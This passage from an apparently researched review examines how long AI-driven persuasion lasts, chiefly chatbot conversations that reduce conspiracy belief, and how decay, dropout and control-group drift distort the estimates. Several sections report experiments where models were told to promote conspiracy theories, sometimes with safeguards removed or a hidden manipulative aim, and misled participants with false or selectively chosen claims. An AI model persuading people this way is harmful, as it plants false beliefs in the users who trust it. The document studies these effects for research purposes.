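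The conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control chat did in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers describe this as a fall of about 20% from the average starting level. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up below 50, the point marked "uncertain", compared with 2% of the control group.

The researchers questioned participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months. At two months, belief differed by 0.03 points from its level right after the conversation (interval −2.2 to 2.3). So among the people who answered, probably no more than 2 points of the 17-point effect had faded. About 14% did not answer. If all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points, about three-quarters of its initial size.

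Participants in this experiment also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories. Their ratings of the ones they had believed at the start immediately fell by 9.4 points after the persuasive conversation and by 3.3 points after the control chat, a difference of 6.1 points. Two months later the difference was 5.3 points. People may remember how they last rated their own theory and repeat the answer to seem consistent, but that is less likely to explain their ratings of 15 other theories, most of which had not come up in the conversation.

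In 2026, *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which said that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that their corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted the corrected data, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. They still report a reduction in belief of about 20% that remained after two months. The more exact figures above come from the original article and may differ slightly in the corrected data.

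Experiments outside this dataset have also found the immediate effect. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, reproduced the results with students in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two further experiments by the original team, in which the standard conversation lowered belief by 11 and 13 points.

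The evidence that the effect lasts is more limited, because it comes mainly from the smaller of the two 2024 experiments. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) provides some support. It studied 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and had a model argue with people who believed conspiracy theories about the attack. Two months later, these people were about half as likely as the control group to believe conspiracy theories about a new event, although this effect was statistically clear in only one of two follow-ups.

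The change in conspiracy beliefs lasted two months, while about 40% of the effect in the political experiments remained after one month. Two differences between the experiments could each help explain this, even if there is nothing special about factual beliefs. First, participants in the conspiracy experiments chose the topic themselves and had just written out their reasons, so they probably cared more about it than people who received a policy issue at random. Second, the model in the conspiracy experiments argued for the side with better evidence, and a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 of its claims as true. In the political experiments, it argued for whatever position the researchers had assigned. Some changes in attitudes also last, as the canvassers in Miami showed.

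A better comparison would measure a factual belief and a related attitude in the same people after the same conversation. For instance, researchers could ask whether a bypass would shorten journeys and whether the town should build it, then ask both questions again two months later.

### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

If good evidence explains why the changes last, it matters whether bad evidence works just as well. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. Because participants started out unsure, their belief had about as much room to rise as to fall, which made the comparison fair.

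| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, these models were about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at refuting them. The main difference was that very large changes were more common when the model argued against the theory. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more in that case, compared with 7% when the model argued for the theory. When told to promote a theory, a fifth model (GPT-5.2) argued against it in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points on average.

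When GPT-4o without safeguards promoted a conspiracy theory, a fact-checking model rated about a quarter of its claims as clearly false. Even the most accurate quarter of its conversations raised belief by 10.7 points. A model can mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out context. This is probably why telling GPT-4o to be accurate reduced the effect by about two-thirds but did not eliminate it.

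After the final ratings, the researchers told misled participants that the first conversation had been deceptive, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. With standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 below. This shows that AI can reverse its own persuasive effect, at least within minutes. But the conditions were very favourable, because the correction came immediately, addressed the specific claims, and included an admission of deception. People misled by a chatbot in ordinary life may never get a correction, let alone one in which those responsible admit the deception.

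The corrections also prevented these experiments from measuring how long the planted beliefs would have lasted, and nobody appears to have measured this elsewhere. The obstacle is ethical, since a two-month follow-up would require leaving people with a false belief for two months. Some models in the political experiments with follow-ups made many false claims, but the researchers later asked participants about their attitudes to policies, not whether they still believed the claims.

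Such a study might find that false beliefs last as long as true ones, since people seem unable to tell true claims from false ones during a conversation. But it might also find that false beliefs fade sooner. Friends, news reports and search results will probably contradict someone who has come to believe in chemtrails. Someone who has stopped believing in them is contradicted less often, unless most of their friends are believers.

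The fourth experiment hints that planted beliefs may be less firm. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to share it. Arguing against the theory reduced the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points. Arguing for it raised that share by at most 8.8 points for any of the four models, too little to distinguish from chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public about claims that might be wrong. That caution would leave the private belief intact, so the result is only weak evidence that the belief would fade.

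### Smaller studies with follow-ups

Three other studies report lasting changes, though not in beliefs about the outside world. In the largest, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, 1,968 people talked to GPT-4 about issues such as housing and immigration. The model tried to either strengthen or weaken their existing view. It lowered their confidence in that view but did not raise it, and the reduction lasted for up to 21 days.

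A conference abstract that seems to describe the same experiment puts the drop at about 4 points (Sevi and Mekik, *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*). In the abstract, 1,293 people answered both surveys, so if the experiments are the same, about a third of participants were missing at the follow-up. AI may weaken conviction more than it strengthens it because people who are already confident have little room to become more so. In the conspiracy experiments, where participants started near the middle of the scale, models raised belief as easily as they lowered it.

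In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) tried to make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. Some of the 400 participants had a structured conversation with a model that explained intellectual humility, asked them to apply it to examples and questioned their assumptions. Their humility score rose by 0.19 points relative to the control group on a seven-point scale, and the difference was the same two weeks later.

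Nearly half of the effect could have faded without the researchers detecting it, despite the apparently perfect retention, because the estimated change between the two surveys has an interval from −0.09 to 0.09. The measure is also easy to influence. Participants had just learned what intellectually humble people are like, and then rated how well such descriptions fitted them. Some may have learned the approved answers and remembered them for two weeks.

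The longest of these follow-ups comes from a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025). A chatbot based on GPT-3.5 argued about legal markets in kidneys and about free trade, using utilitarian, moral-duty, emotional or narrative arguments. All four kinds shifted attitudes at first, and most of the changes remained after a week. After seven weeks only the narrative arguments had a detectable effect on their own, but the combined effect of all the arguments persisted at 18 weeks. This doesn't establish that narrative arguments last longest, because with four kinds of argument and several follow-ups, one kind can easily stay statistically significant by chance. The results do suggest that some attitude change can last four months, as the political follow-ups also show.

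### Did people think it through?

The most common explanation for lasting change comes from the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments in a message. People who have the time and motivation to do this take what the model calls the central route. They judge the arguments on their merits and connect them with what they already know, and the views they form last and hold up against counterarguments. Other people take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert or how many arguments there are. Their views also change, but the change is more likely to fade.

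Costello and colleagues suggested in 2024 that their participants had taken the central route, meaning they had thought carefully about the arguments, partly because the effect had lasted and spread to other theories. Using careful thought to explain why the effect lasted is then circular, because its durability was part of the evidence for careful thought. The explanation needs independent evidence that participants were thinking carefully.

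*Just the Facts* changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which ones affected how much belief fell. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points. The drop was similar, between 9.1 and 13.8 points, when the researchers told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, asked the model only to inform, or had it write about half as much. When they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

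In a second experiment, a single message that answered the participant's reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation (interval 58% to 101%), so most of the effect doesn't require building rapport or gradually wearing the person down. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) found that AI conversations reduced Republicans' belief in claims of fraud in the 2020 election more than simply telling them the claim was incorrect.

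People who like to examine their own beliefs also seem to respond more. In the first 2024 experiment, the effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation on a scale of open-minded thinking. This would be expected if thinking causes the change in belief, but participants filled in the scale about 12 days after the conversation. Having changed their minds might have led some to describe themselves as more open-minded. Costello and colleagues consider this unlikely because the treatment and control groups had similar scores.

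These results support the view that arguments change conspiracy beliefs. They do not show why the changes last, because *Just the Facts* measured belief right after the conversation. Each altered version also had about 130 to 160 people, so the tests could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect.

The political experiments are a problem for this explanation, because their most persuasive conversations were also full of facts, yet most of the effect faded. Factual argument may be necessary for a lasting change, but it can't be sufficient. People may have treated the two kinds of conversation differently. A believer who sees an answer to their own evidence has a reason to study it, whereas someone who receives 37 claims about a policy they have barely considered may just notice that there are a lot of them. Consistent with this, cutting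 the number of claims by about a third did not detectably reduce the effect of the conspiracy conversations, while in the political ones the number of claims was closely correlated with the size of the effect.

If people were impressed by quantity in the political conversations, the theory predicts that attitudes changed by the AI's many rapid claims should have faded faster than attitudes changed by slower human persuaders. The long follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues showed no sign of this. Perhaps people can still think carefully when claims come quickly, because the text stays on the screen and they can pick out the claim that matters to them. Or perhaps a typed chat with a stranger about an assigned policy prompts little careful thought, whether the stranger is a person or an AI. The second explanation fits better with how much both effects faded, and it would make the result consistent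 with the theory, but it remains a guess because nobody measured how carefully participants were thinking.

### What people remember and what they hear next

The Waterloo thesis gives some evidence that a change in belief can last without people remembering the argument for it. Participants who vividly remembered talking to the AI had changed their attitudes more, but how accurately they remembered its arguments made no difference. This fits the older suggestion that people judge an argument when they hear it, then keep the judgment and forget the reasons.

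But the thesis doesn't show that a vivid memory causes lasting change. People may remember the conversation vividly because it changed their minds. The American election experiment also found a possible link between memory and lasting change, but that could have been chance. To test whether memory matters, researchers could randomly split participants into three groups. A few weeks after the conversation, they could remind the first group of the arguments, remind the second only that the conversation took place, and leave the third alone.

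Whether a change in belief lasts may depend more on what people hear afterwards than on what they remember. After a chat about housing or immigration, participants keep hearing others argue about these subjects, often for the opposite side, whereas many who chat about a conspiracy theory will hear nothing more about it for months. On this view, the new belief about the theory lasted because nobody challenged it.

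The corrections in the conspiracy-promoting experiments show that this could work in principle, since one counter-argument wiped out a change of 12 to 14 points. But a challenge doesn't always succeed. In Miami, the effect of the canvassers' conversations outlasted the effect of an attack advertisement. These two results are compatible, because an advertisement is a much weaker challenge than a second conversation that answers every claim of the first.

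Believers whose friends and relatives share their theory are likely to hear it defended again soon. *Just the Facts* measured this kind of social support. Among the quarter of participants with the most support, the conversation lowered belief by 7.3 points relative to the control group, compared with 13.1 points for participants as a whole. This difference may not be real, because the relationship between social support and the size of the effect was too weak to distinguish from zero. These participants' answers two months later are more informative. If changes last because nobody argues against them, theirs should fade much faster than changes in people whose friends never mention the subject.

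### Forgetting who said it

The last explanation predicts that persuasion can grow with time. Suppose people read a leaflet arguing that a new pesticide is harmless, then see a note at the bottom disclosing that the manufacturer paid for it. They discount the argument at first. A month later, they may remember the argument but not the note, and be more convinced than they were when they first read it. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. It requires a strong message and a reason to reject it, and people must forget the reason faster than the message.

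Some people distrust AI, but their distrust leaves little initially rejected persuasion that could take effect later. Across three experiments, the debunking effect was about 2 points larger for each additional point on a seven-point trust scale, but people with low trust still lowered their belief by almost 11 points. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 participants in which the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human. In the comparison with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was human or AI, so participants had no AI label that they could hold against the message and later forget.

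The follow-ups don't show the growth that the sleeper effect predicts. On average, effects on conspiracy beliefs stayed level and effects on political attitudes shrank. An average could still hide a sleeper effect among people who distrust AI, if their belief kept falling while other people's rose again. The first 2024 experiment measured participants' trust in AI beforehand and their belief two months later, so researchers could check this without collecting new data.

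The sleeper effect is a more serious possibility for the false beliefs that models induced in the 2026 experiments. The researchers first showed people a convincing case, then gave them a strong reason to reject it by revealing the deception and rebutting the false claims. If participants forget the correction but remember some suggestive detail about chemtrails, the belief could partly return. The published measurements end right after the correction, too early to show whether this happens.

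## How the decay of an effect is estimated, and what distorts the estimate

Researchers usually report a follow-up result as one number, the percentage of the original effect that remains, such as 36% after a month or 14% after most of a year. Estimating what would remain after a week or after two years requires knowing how the effect declines over time, which hardly any study of AI persuasion has measured. The percentage can also be wrong, often in a predictable direction.

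### Retention and half-life

In symbols, with E(t) for the persuasive effect at time t, retention is:

R(t) = E(t) / E(0)

The simplest assumption about what happens between the two measurements is exponential decay, which means that the effect loses the same fraction of whatever is left in every month. The half-life h, the time the effect takes to halve, then describes the entire curve:

R(t) = (1/2)^(t/h), which gives h = t × ln 2 / (−ln R(t))

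With a half-life of one month, 50% remains after one month, 25% after two and 12.5% after three.

A single follow-up is enough to calculate a half-life, but it can't show whether the decay is exponential. Every curve starts at 100%, and an exponential can pass through any one later point, but so can a straight line or a curve that drops sharply on the first day and then stays flat. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a single follow-up of 47 people after 14 to 16 days, and acknowledges that the longer course of the change remains unknown.

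Two results on political attitudes show how inaccurate an estimated half-life can be. The calculation is only an illustration because it combines results from two different experiments.

In the one-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the effect remained, which implies a half-life of 23 days. At that rate, 0.01% would be left after ten months. In the later comparison with expert humans, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over about ten months. That leaves 15% by these rounded figures (the article gives 14%) and implies a half-life of 3.6 months. But with that half-life, 83% would have remained after one month, about twice what the one-month study found.

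One exponential therefore cannot fit both results. Chance is an unlikely explanation. Allowing for the margins of error, the one-month results imply a half-life of roughly two weeks to a month, and the ten-month result implies two to five months. The two experiments may have had different rates of decay. Or the effect may fade quickly at first and slowly later, which a curve with two parts can describe:

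R(t) = p + (1 − p) × (1/2)^(t/h)

Here p is a part that never fades, and the rest decays with half-life h. A lasting part of 14% and a half-life of 18 days for the rest give 40% at one month and 14% at ten. Other curves fit just as well:

| Curve | 1 month | 3 months | 10 months | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, half-life 0.76 months | 40% | 6% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Exponential, half-life 3.6 months | 83% | 56% | 15% | 1% |
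| 14% lasts forever, the rest has a half-life of 18 days | 40% | 16% | 14% | 14% |
| 25% has a half-life of a year, the rest has one of two weeks | 40% | 22% | 14% | 6% |
| Decay that keeps slowing: R(t) = (1 + 5.5t)^(−0.49) | 40% | 25% | 14% | 9% |

The last three curves match at one month and ten months but differ at other times, and a third follow-up might not show which is right. At three months, for example, they predict that between 2.1 and 3.2 points of a 12.9-point effect would remain. The ten-month estimate had a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so another survey of the same precision could hardly tell the curves apart. The part of the effect described as lasting "forever" is only the part that had not visibly faded by the last survey.

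A decay curve can flatten even if nobody changed their mind for good. Suppose the change has a half-life of one week in half the participants and six months in the other half. The average change drops steeply while the first group reverts, then levels off, even though every participant's change is fading exponentially. The same thing happens if persuasion fades faster on some issues than on others.

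### How precise the percentage is

The interval for the ten-month effect is 0.4 to 3.3 points, which puts retention between 3% and 26%, around the estimate of 14%. Almost all of the effect could have faded, or about a quarter could have survived. Hackenburg and colleagues also combined follow-ups after about ten months with some after about five. If the effect was still shrinking between five and ten months, the combined figure is a little too high for ten months.

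That range ignores the uncertainty in the immediate effect. Leaving it out makes little difference when the immediate effect is large and precisely estimated. In the one-month study, including it widens the range for the first set of conversations by less than half a percentage point at each end. The uncertainty matters much more when the immediate effect is small. In the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues, the immediate gap between the two chatbots was 2.9 points, with an interval from 2.0 to 3.7. If 0.75 points remained a month later, retention could be anything from 20% to 38%, even ignoring any uncertainty in the 0.75.

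### Who answers the second survey

Some people never return for the follow-up survey, and they may differ from those who do. The persuasion will look more durable than it was if people who have gone back to their old opinion are less interested in another survey, and less durable if people return because they resented being argued with and want to say so. Dropout is especially harmful when it differs between the treatment and control groups, because the groups are then no longer comparable.

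Researchers can calculate the immediate and later effects from the same people, so that a change in who answers isn't mistaken for decay, though they still can't tell what happened to the people who left. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in the ten-month follow-up, where the 12.9 points come from the conversations they later asked about again. They also did it in the one-month study, which included only people who had answered both surveys.

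Researchers can estimate how much the missing people could matter in several ways. They can give more weight to returning participants who resemble those who left, though this corrects only for characteristics they measured. They can also calculate bounds. If 90% of one group returns and 85% of the other, they remove the surplus from the first group and estimate the effect twice, once without that group's most persuaded members and once without its least persuaded. If the result holds in both estimates, unequal dropout is unlikely to explain it.

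In the ten-month follow-up, return rates did not differ between people who had talked to AI and people who had talked to humans, and AI's lead over humans held under both methods. These checks support the claim that AI stayed ahead, but the 14% retention figure depends on a different comparison, between AI and the control group. For the one-month study, the supplement's dropout tables cover the first survey, in which fewer than 4% of participants were missing, but not the survey a month later.

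Lin and colleagues preregistered a harsher assumption, that the 16% of participants who did not return had fully reverted to their original preference. This lowered their main estimate of retention from 34% to 25%. The check in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* was much weaker. It found no link between dropout and gender, but only six people had dropped out, so it could have detected only an extreme difference. Gender is also not the main characteristic to worry about.

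### Immediate effects that are too large

Anything that inflates the immediate effect makes retention look too low. Politeness may do this, because someone who has just spent ten minutes with a chatbot that was plainly trying to persuade them may report more agreement than they feel. If 3 of the 12.9 points were politeness that vanished after the survey, the real effect was 9.9 points, and the 1.9 points that remained would be 19% of it rather than 15%. If people still remember months later what the researchers seemed to want, some of the lasting effect is also politeness, and the bias runs the other way.

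The best remedy is to hide the connection between the persuasion and the questions, as the canvassing researchers in Miami did with a survey that seemed unrelated to the visits. This is harder when the chatbot is part of the survey. Measuring behaviour that takes money, time or effort also helps, though people may donate out of politeness to a charity that the researchers have just promoted.

Following up only the strongest result has a similar effect. Suppose researchers test 20 chatbot instructions, each of which truly moves opinion by 8 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will appear to move opinion by almost 12 points. If the researchers follow up only that one and half of its true effect remains, they will divide 4 points by 12 and report retention of about a third instead of half.

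This problem arises when researchers follow up only the most persuasive model or only the participants who moved furthest. They can avoid it by choosing what to follow up before seeing the results, or by measuring the chosen condition's immediate effect again with new people. Hackenburg and colleagues used a related method to estimate the effect of their most persuasive combinations. A statistical model picked the 500 most promising conversations, using a prediction for each one based on data that excluded it. For the one-month follow-up, they used conversations with GPT-4o, which had also written the static message, so that the comparison between formats was fair. In the ten-month study, they invited everyone back.

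Researchers can also choose when to follow up, which outcomes to report and whether to publish the follow-up at all. Lasting effects make better headlines, so these choices will usually make persuasion look too durable. Registering the plan beforehand limits them. Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister their ten-month follow-up, but they reused the statistical models they had preregistered for the main experiments, which left them less room to adjust the analysis. Lin and colleagues did not preregister the direct comparison of the two chatbots at follow-up or the analysis of vote choice.

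### Remembered answers and repeated questions

When participants repeat an earlier answer to seem consistent, researchers overestimate how much of the effect remains. This is more plausible after ten days than after ten months. It is also more plausible for a striking question, such as whether the moon landing was faked, than for one of several similar questions about tax. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking related questions that participants have not seen before.

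Each survey may also remind people of the conversation. A participant who has to reconsider a conspiracy theory after ten days might recall the chatbot's arguments and therefore remember them better at two months. More of the effect would then remain at two months than it would in ordinary life, where people get no such reminder. This may have contributed to the flat curve in the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, who surveyed people at both dates, whereas the political studies followed up only once. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some participants to skip the ten-day survey. A smaller effect in that group at two months would show that the extra survey had helped to preserve it.

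Repeated participation can instead make an effect look more short-lived than it was. In the experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, people could take part several times, and some discussed the same issue in more than one experiment. Someone in the control group for an issue might therefore hear the arguments about it later, which would bring the control group closer to the treatment group.

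### When the control group moves

A shrinking effect sounds like people returning to their old views. But the gap between two groups can close from either side.

*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett, 2025) studied 375 people who held a strong misconception about psychology. Some had a personalised conversation with an AI that tried to correct it, some read a textbook-style passage, and some had a neutral conversation with an AI. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data. Right after the session, belief in the misconception was 36.6 points lower in the personalised group than in the neutral group. The difference was 29.6 points after ten days and 20.8 after two months, so 57% of the initial difference remained at two months.

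The gap had shrunk by almost 16 points, but belief in the personalised group had risen by only 6. Belief in the neutral control group had fallen by nearly 10 points, although nobody had corrected that belief. About 62% of the apparent decay therefore came from the control group.

Regression to the mean is probably part of the reason. The researchers targeted whichever misconception each participant had rated highest, and some of those ratings were probably high partly by chance. Someone who clicked 95 might have clicked 80 on another day, so later ratings tend to be lower even without persuasion. The neutral group's exact share is uncertain because of dropout. Only 80% of that group returned at two months, compared with 88% of the personalised group and 92% of the textbook group. If the missing members of the neutral group believed in their misconceptions much more strongly than the researchers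 assumed, the group's share could be as low as 39%, or 53% if the assumed beliefs have to stay within the 0 to 100 scale.

The randomised comparison remains valid despite this drift. After two months, belief was still about 21 points lower than it would have been without the personalised conversation, provided that dropout hasn't distorted the comparison. But the drift changes how the decay should be interpreted, because some of the "lost" effect was a correction that would have happened anyway and that the conversation only brought forward. Had the researchers followed only the personalised group, they would have seen a loss of 6 points instead of 16 and overestimated how much of the effect remained. If belief in a control group rises instead, leaving that group out makes a correction look less durable than it is.

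Events between the surveys can change the control group's views too. Suppose a chatbot persuades people to support housing on the disused railway yard, and a month later the local paper prints the same arguments. The control group catches up, so retention falls even though nobody has forgotten anything. If opponents of the housing campaign instead, they may win back the people the chatbot persuaded. That is real decay, but it depends as much on the campaign as on the chatbot. Surveying the control group at the same time captures the total effect of such events, but can't separate it from forgetting. Studying many issues makes the result depend less on any one event, and asking people what they have since read or heard can help explain it.

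Calculating retention also requires that the persuasion happened at one known moment. In the eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues, people encountered the topic at different times, several times or never, so there is no single immediate effect to divide the later effect by.

### When a follow-up finds no significant effect

Follow-up studies often report that an effect was "no longer significant", which does not show that it has disappeared. Suppose a conversation moves opinion by 8 points at first, and a smaller follow-up sample gives an estimate of 3 points with an interval from −3 to 9. The result is not significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes 8, so the effect may not have faded at all.

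A follow-up will often fail to detect an effect that remains, because decay shrinks the effect while dropout shrinks the sample. Lin and colleagues simulated 400 scenarios in which some of the effect always remained. The immediate effect was significant in 83% of them, but the difference between the groups at follow-up was significant in only 41%. In their real data, comparing the groups at follow-up suggested that 42% of the effect on Harris supporters' likelihood of voting remained, and 36% of the effect on Trump supporters', but neither remaining effect was statistically distinguishable from zero.

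Their preferred method, which compares each person's change at follow-up with the same person's immediate change, detected the remaining effect in 85% of the simulations. But people's answers vary slightly from one survey to the next, and the simulations leave this variation out of the first two answers. With it, the second answer would help predict the third even if nobody had been persuaded, because two imprecise readings of a stable opinion are better than one. The method would then show "retention" of up to about 50%, even after taking the first answer into account. In real data, this would pull the estimate towards a figure just under one half. This is a reason to give more weight to the 26% from the direct comparison than to the 34% from the preferred method, even though the 26% is so imprecise.

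An effect can seem to have decayed when it has only lost statistical significance. In the psychology experiment, Corbett reported that the personalised conversation and the textbook passage had "converged" by two months, because the difference between them was no longer significant. According to Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, the personalised group's lead was 9.8 points at first, 12.9 after ten days and 8.2 after two months. The estimated loss was 1.6 points, with an interval from −5.1 to 8.2. The original analysis had fewer people at two months and used a stricter test to allow for multiple comparisons, which probably explains the lost significance better than convergence does.

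To find out whether an effect has faded, researchers need to test directly whether the gap between the persuaded group and the control group has shrunk. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) tests separately whether there is an effect after two weeks and how the effect changed. For the second question, it tests whether support declined less after the persuasive conversation than after a neutral one. Only a growing gap could pass this test. If the effect lasted fully, both groups would decline equally and the gap would stay the same, so failing the test is not evidence that the effect faded.

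Whether decay is measured in points or percentages also affects the conclusion. In the one-month study, the lead of conversation over a written message shrank by a statistically significant 2.8 points, but the effects of both formats may still have faded at the same percentage rate. If both had kept 40% of their effect, a lead of 2.9 points would have shrunk to 1.2, and that loss of 1.7 points is within the margin of error of the measured 2.8.

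To show that an effect has gone, or that it has not faded, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide in advance how small a difference counts as negligible, then check whether the whole interval around their estimate falls within that limit. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues used this test to check whether the personalised group's lead over the textbook group had stayed the same. The test passed with a limit of 7.5 points but not with one of 5. They had chosen the limits after seeing the data, and 7.5 points is three-quarters of the original lead, so they concluded only that they had detected no change.

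The same reasoning applies to the human persuaders whose effect was "no longer detectable" after most of a year. The interval reaches 1.9 points, about a quarter of the original 7.3, so the result shows that the effect disappeared only if a remaining effect of that size counts as negligible.

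## Whether persuasive effects differ between people

Persuasive effects are averages, so a chatbot that raises support for a policy by 2 points out of 100 may have moved everyone by 2 points, or it may have moved 2% of people from total opposition to total support and left the rest unchanged.

The claim that persuasion has "uniform effects" can therefore mean several things:

- **Same direction:** an argument for a policy doesn't turn anyone against it.
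- **Similar groups:** men and women, or left and right, move by similar amounts on average.
- **Similar individuals:** each person moves by about the same amount.

Researchers can test the direction and size of the effect in any group they have measured by comparing members who were exposed to persuasion with members in the control group. Coppock found that opposing political camps move in parallel, but individuals within each camp could still differ in how much they move. For example, if the 2% who switch sides are half men and half women, comparing men with women will show no difference.

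### Why nobody can observe the effect on one person

The effect on one person is the difference between her opinion after the conversation and the opinion she would have had at that moment without it. Researchers can observe only one of these opinions. The change in her answer from before the conversation to after it is a poor substitute, because people often answer slightly differently the second time even if nobody has tried to persuade them.

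This limits what we can learn about individuals from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 1,035 adults asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the model had a hidden aim, such as encouraging risky investment. The researchers then tested how well language models could predict each person's change in belief. Predictions correlated with actual changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, so they accounted for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation. But these were before-and-after changes, and some of the variation would have occurred without any hidden aim. A model could therefore predict the changes well without identifying who is easy to manipulate.

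Comparing the spread of answers in the persuaded and control groups can show whether people responded differently. If a conversation moves everyone by the same amount, the spread stays the same, so a difference in spread that is too large to be chance means that the effect varied between people. If the standard deviation of the answers is S₁ in the persuaded group and S₀ in the control group, the standard deviation of the individual effects lies between |S₁ − S₀| and S₁ + S₀. With standard deviations of 27 and 25 points, for example, it could be anything from 2 to 52 points.

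People may have responded differently to persuasion even if answers are equally spread in the treatment and control groups. Suppose answers in the control group average 50, with a standard deviation of 25. If persuasion moves 2% of people from 0 to 100, the standard deviation becomes 24.9, which no study could distinguish from 25. Counting the answers would show fewer zeros and more hundreds.

Even that can fail. Suppose that without a conversation, half of a group would answer 40 and half would answer 60. The conversation raises the first half to 62 and lowers the second half to 42. The overall spread of answers is the same as if everyone had moved up by 2, although the real effects were +22 and −18. Asking for opinions beforehand would reveal this if people's first answers showed which half they belonged to. An exact swap like this would be unlikely, but less exact swaps could still hide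 a lot of variation.

In the conspiracy experiments of 2026, GPT-4o had about the same average effect whether it argued for or against a theory, but very large changes were more common when it argued against. Part of the reason may be that participants' belief started at 55 on average, which left more room to fall than to rise. The experiments had no group without persuasion, so Costello and colleagues could not tell how much of the spread in either group was ordinary fluctuation.

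Researchers could get closer to individual effects by having the same person hold many conversations on different issues, each randomly assigned to be persuasive or neutral. This would estimate how persuadable that person is in general, but not how far any one conversation moved them.

### Room to move

Persuasive effects differ most clearly by people's prior opinions. In the 2025 *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 points across all participants, but 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed with the position.

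Opponents can show larger effects in points without being more persuadable, because they start further from the top of the scale. Someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points, however good the argument. Suppose a conversation closes 19% of the distance between each person's starting point and 100. If opponents start at 20 on average and participants as a whole at 50 (both invented figures), the average effects will be 15.2 and 9.5 points. The effect is larger for opponents in points but the same for both groups as a share of the remaining distance. Neither measure is uniquely correct, so anyone claiming that effects are uniform has to specify which one they are using.

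The scale also can't show some changes in people already at one end. A supporter who answers 100 may become more certain or more willing to campaign and still answer 100.

In the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues, an average over all of a candidate's supporters would badly understate the effect on those whose turnout was in doubt. When asked how likely they were to vote, at least half of Trump's supporters had already answered 100%. Among those who had answered less than 100%, people who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot said they were 4.0 points more likely to vote than people who talked to a pro-Harris one. Among those already at 100%, the gap was 0.8 points. For Harris supporters, the corresponding gaps were 5.2 and 0.5 points.

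Starting points can also make persuasion seem to have backfired when it hasn't. In Poland, when a chatbot argued for Nawrocki without using facts, his own supporters moved 3.3 points towards his rival. This may be regression to the mean rather than an exception to the rule that people move in the same direction, because it is a before-and-after change among people who started near one end of the scale. Lin and colleagues give this explanation for a similar decline in voting likelihood among people who had started at 100%. Showing a real backfire would require a comparison with Nawrocki supporters who had a neutral chat.

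Room to move doesn't explain every difference. In the Massachusetts experiment, participants with strong views heard the case for the other side, so both camps had plenty of room to move. The chatbot raised support for legalising psychedelics by 14.8 points among strong opponents but lowered it by only 5.6 points among strong supporters. With 99 opponents and 209 supporters, this gap is borderline statistically significant. The case for legalisation may also have been stronger than the case against.

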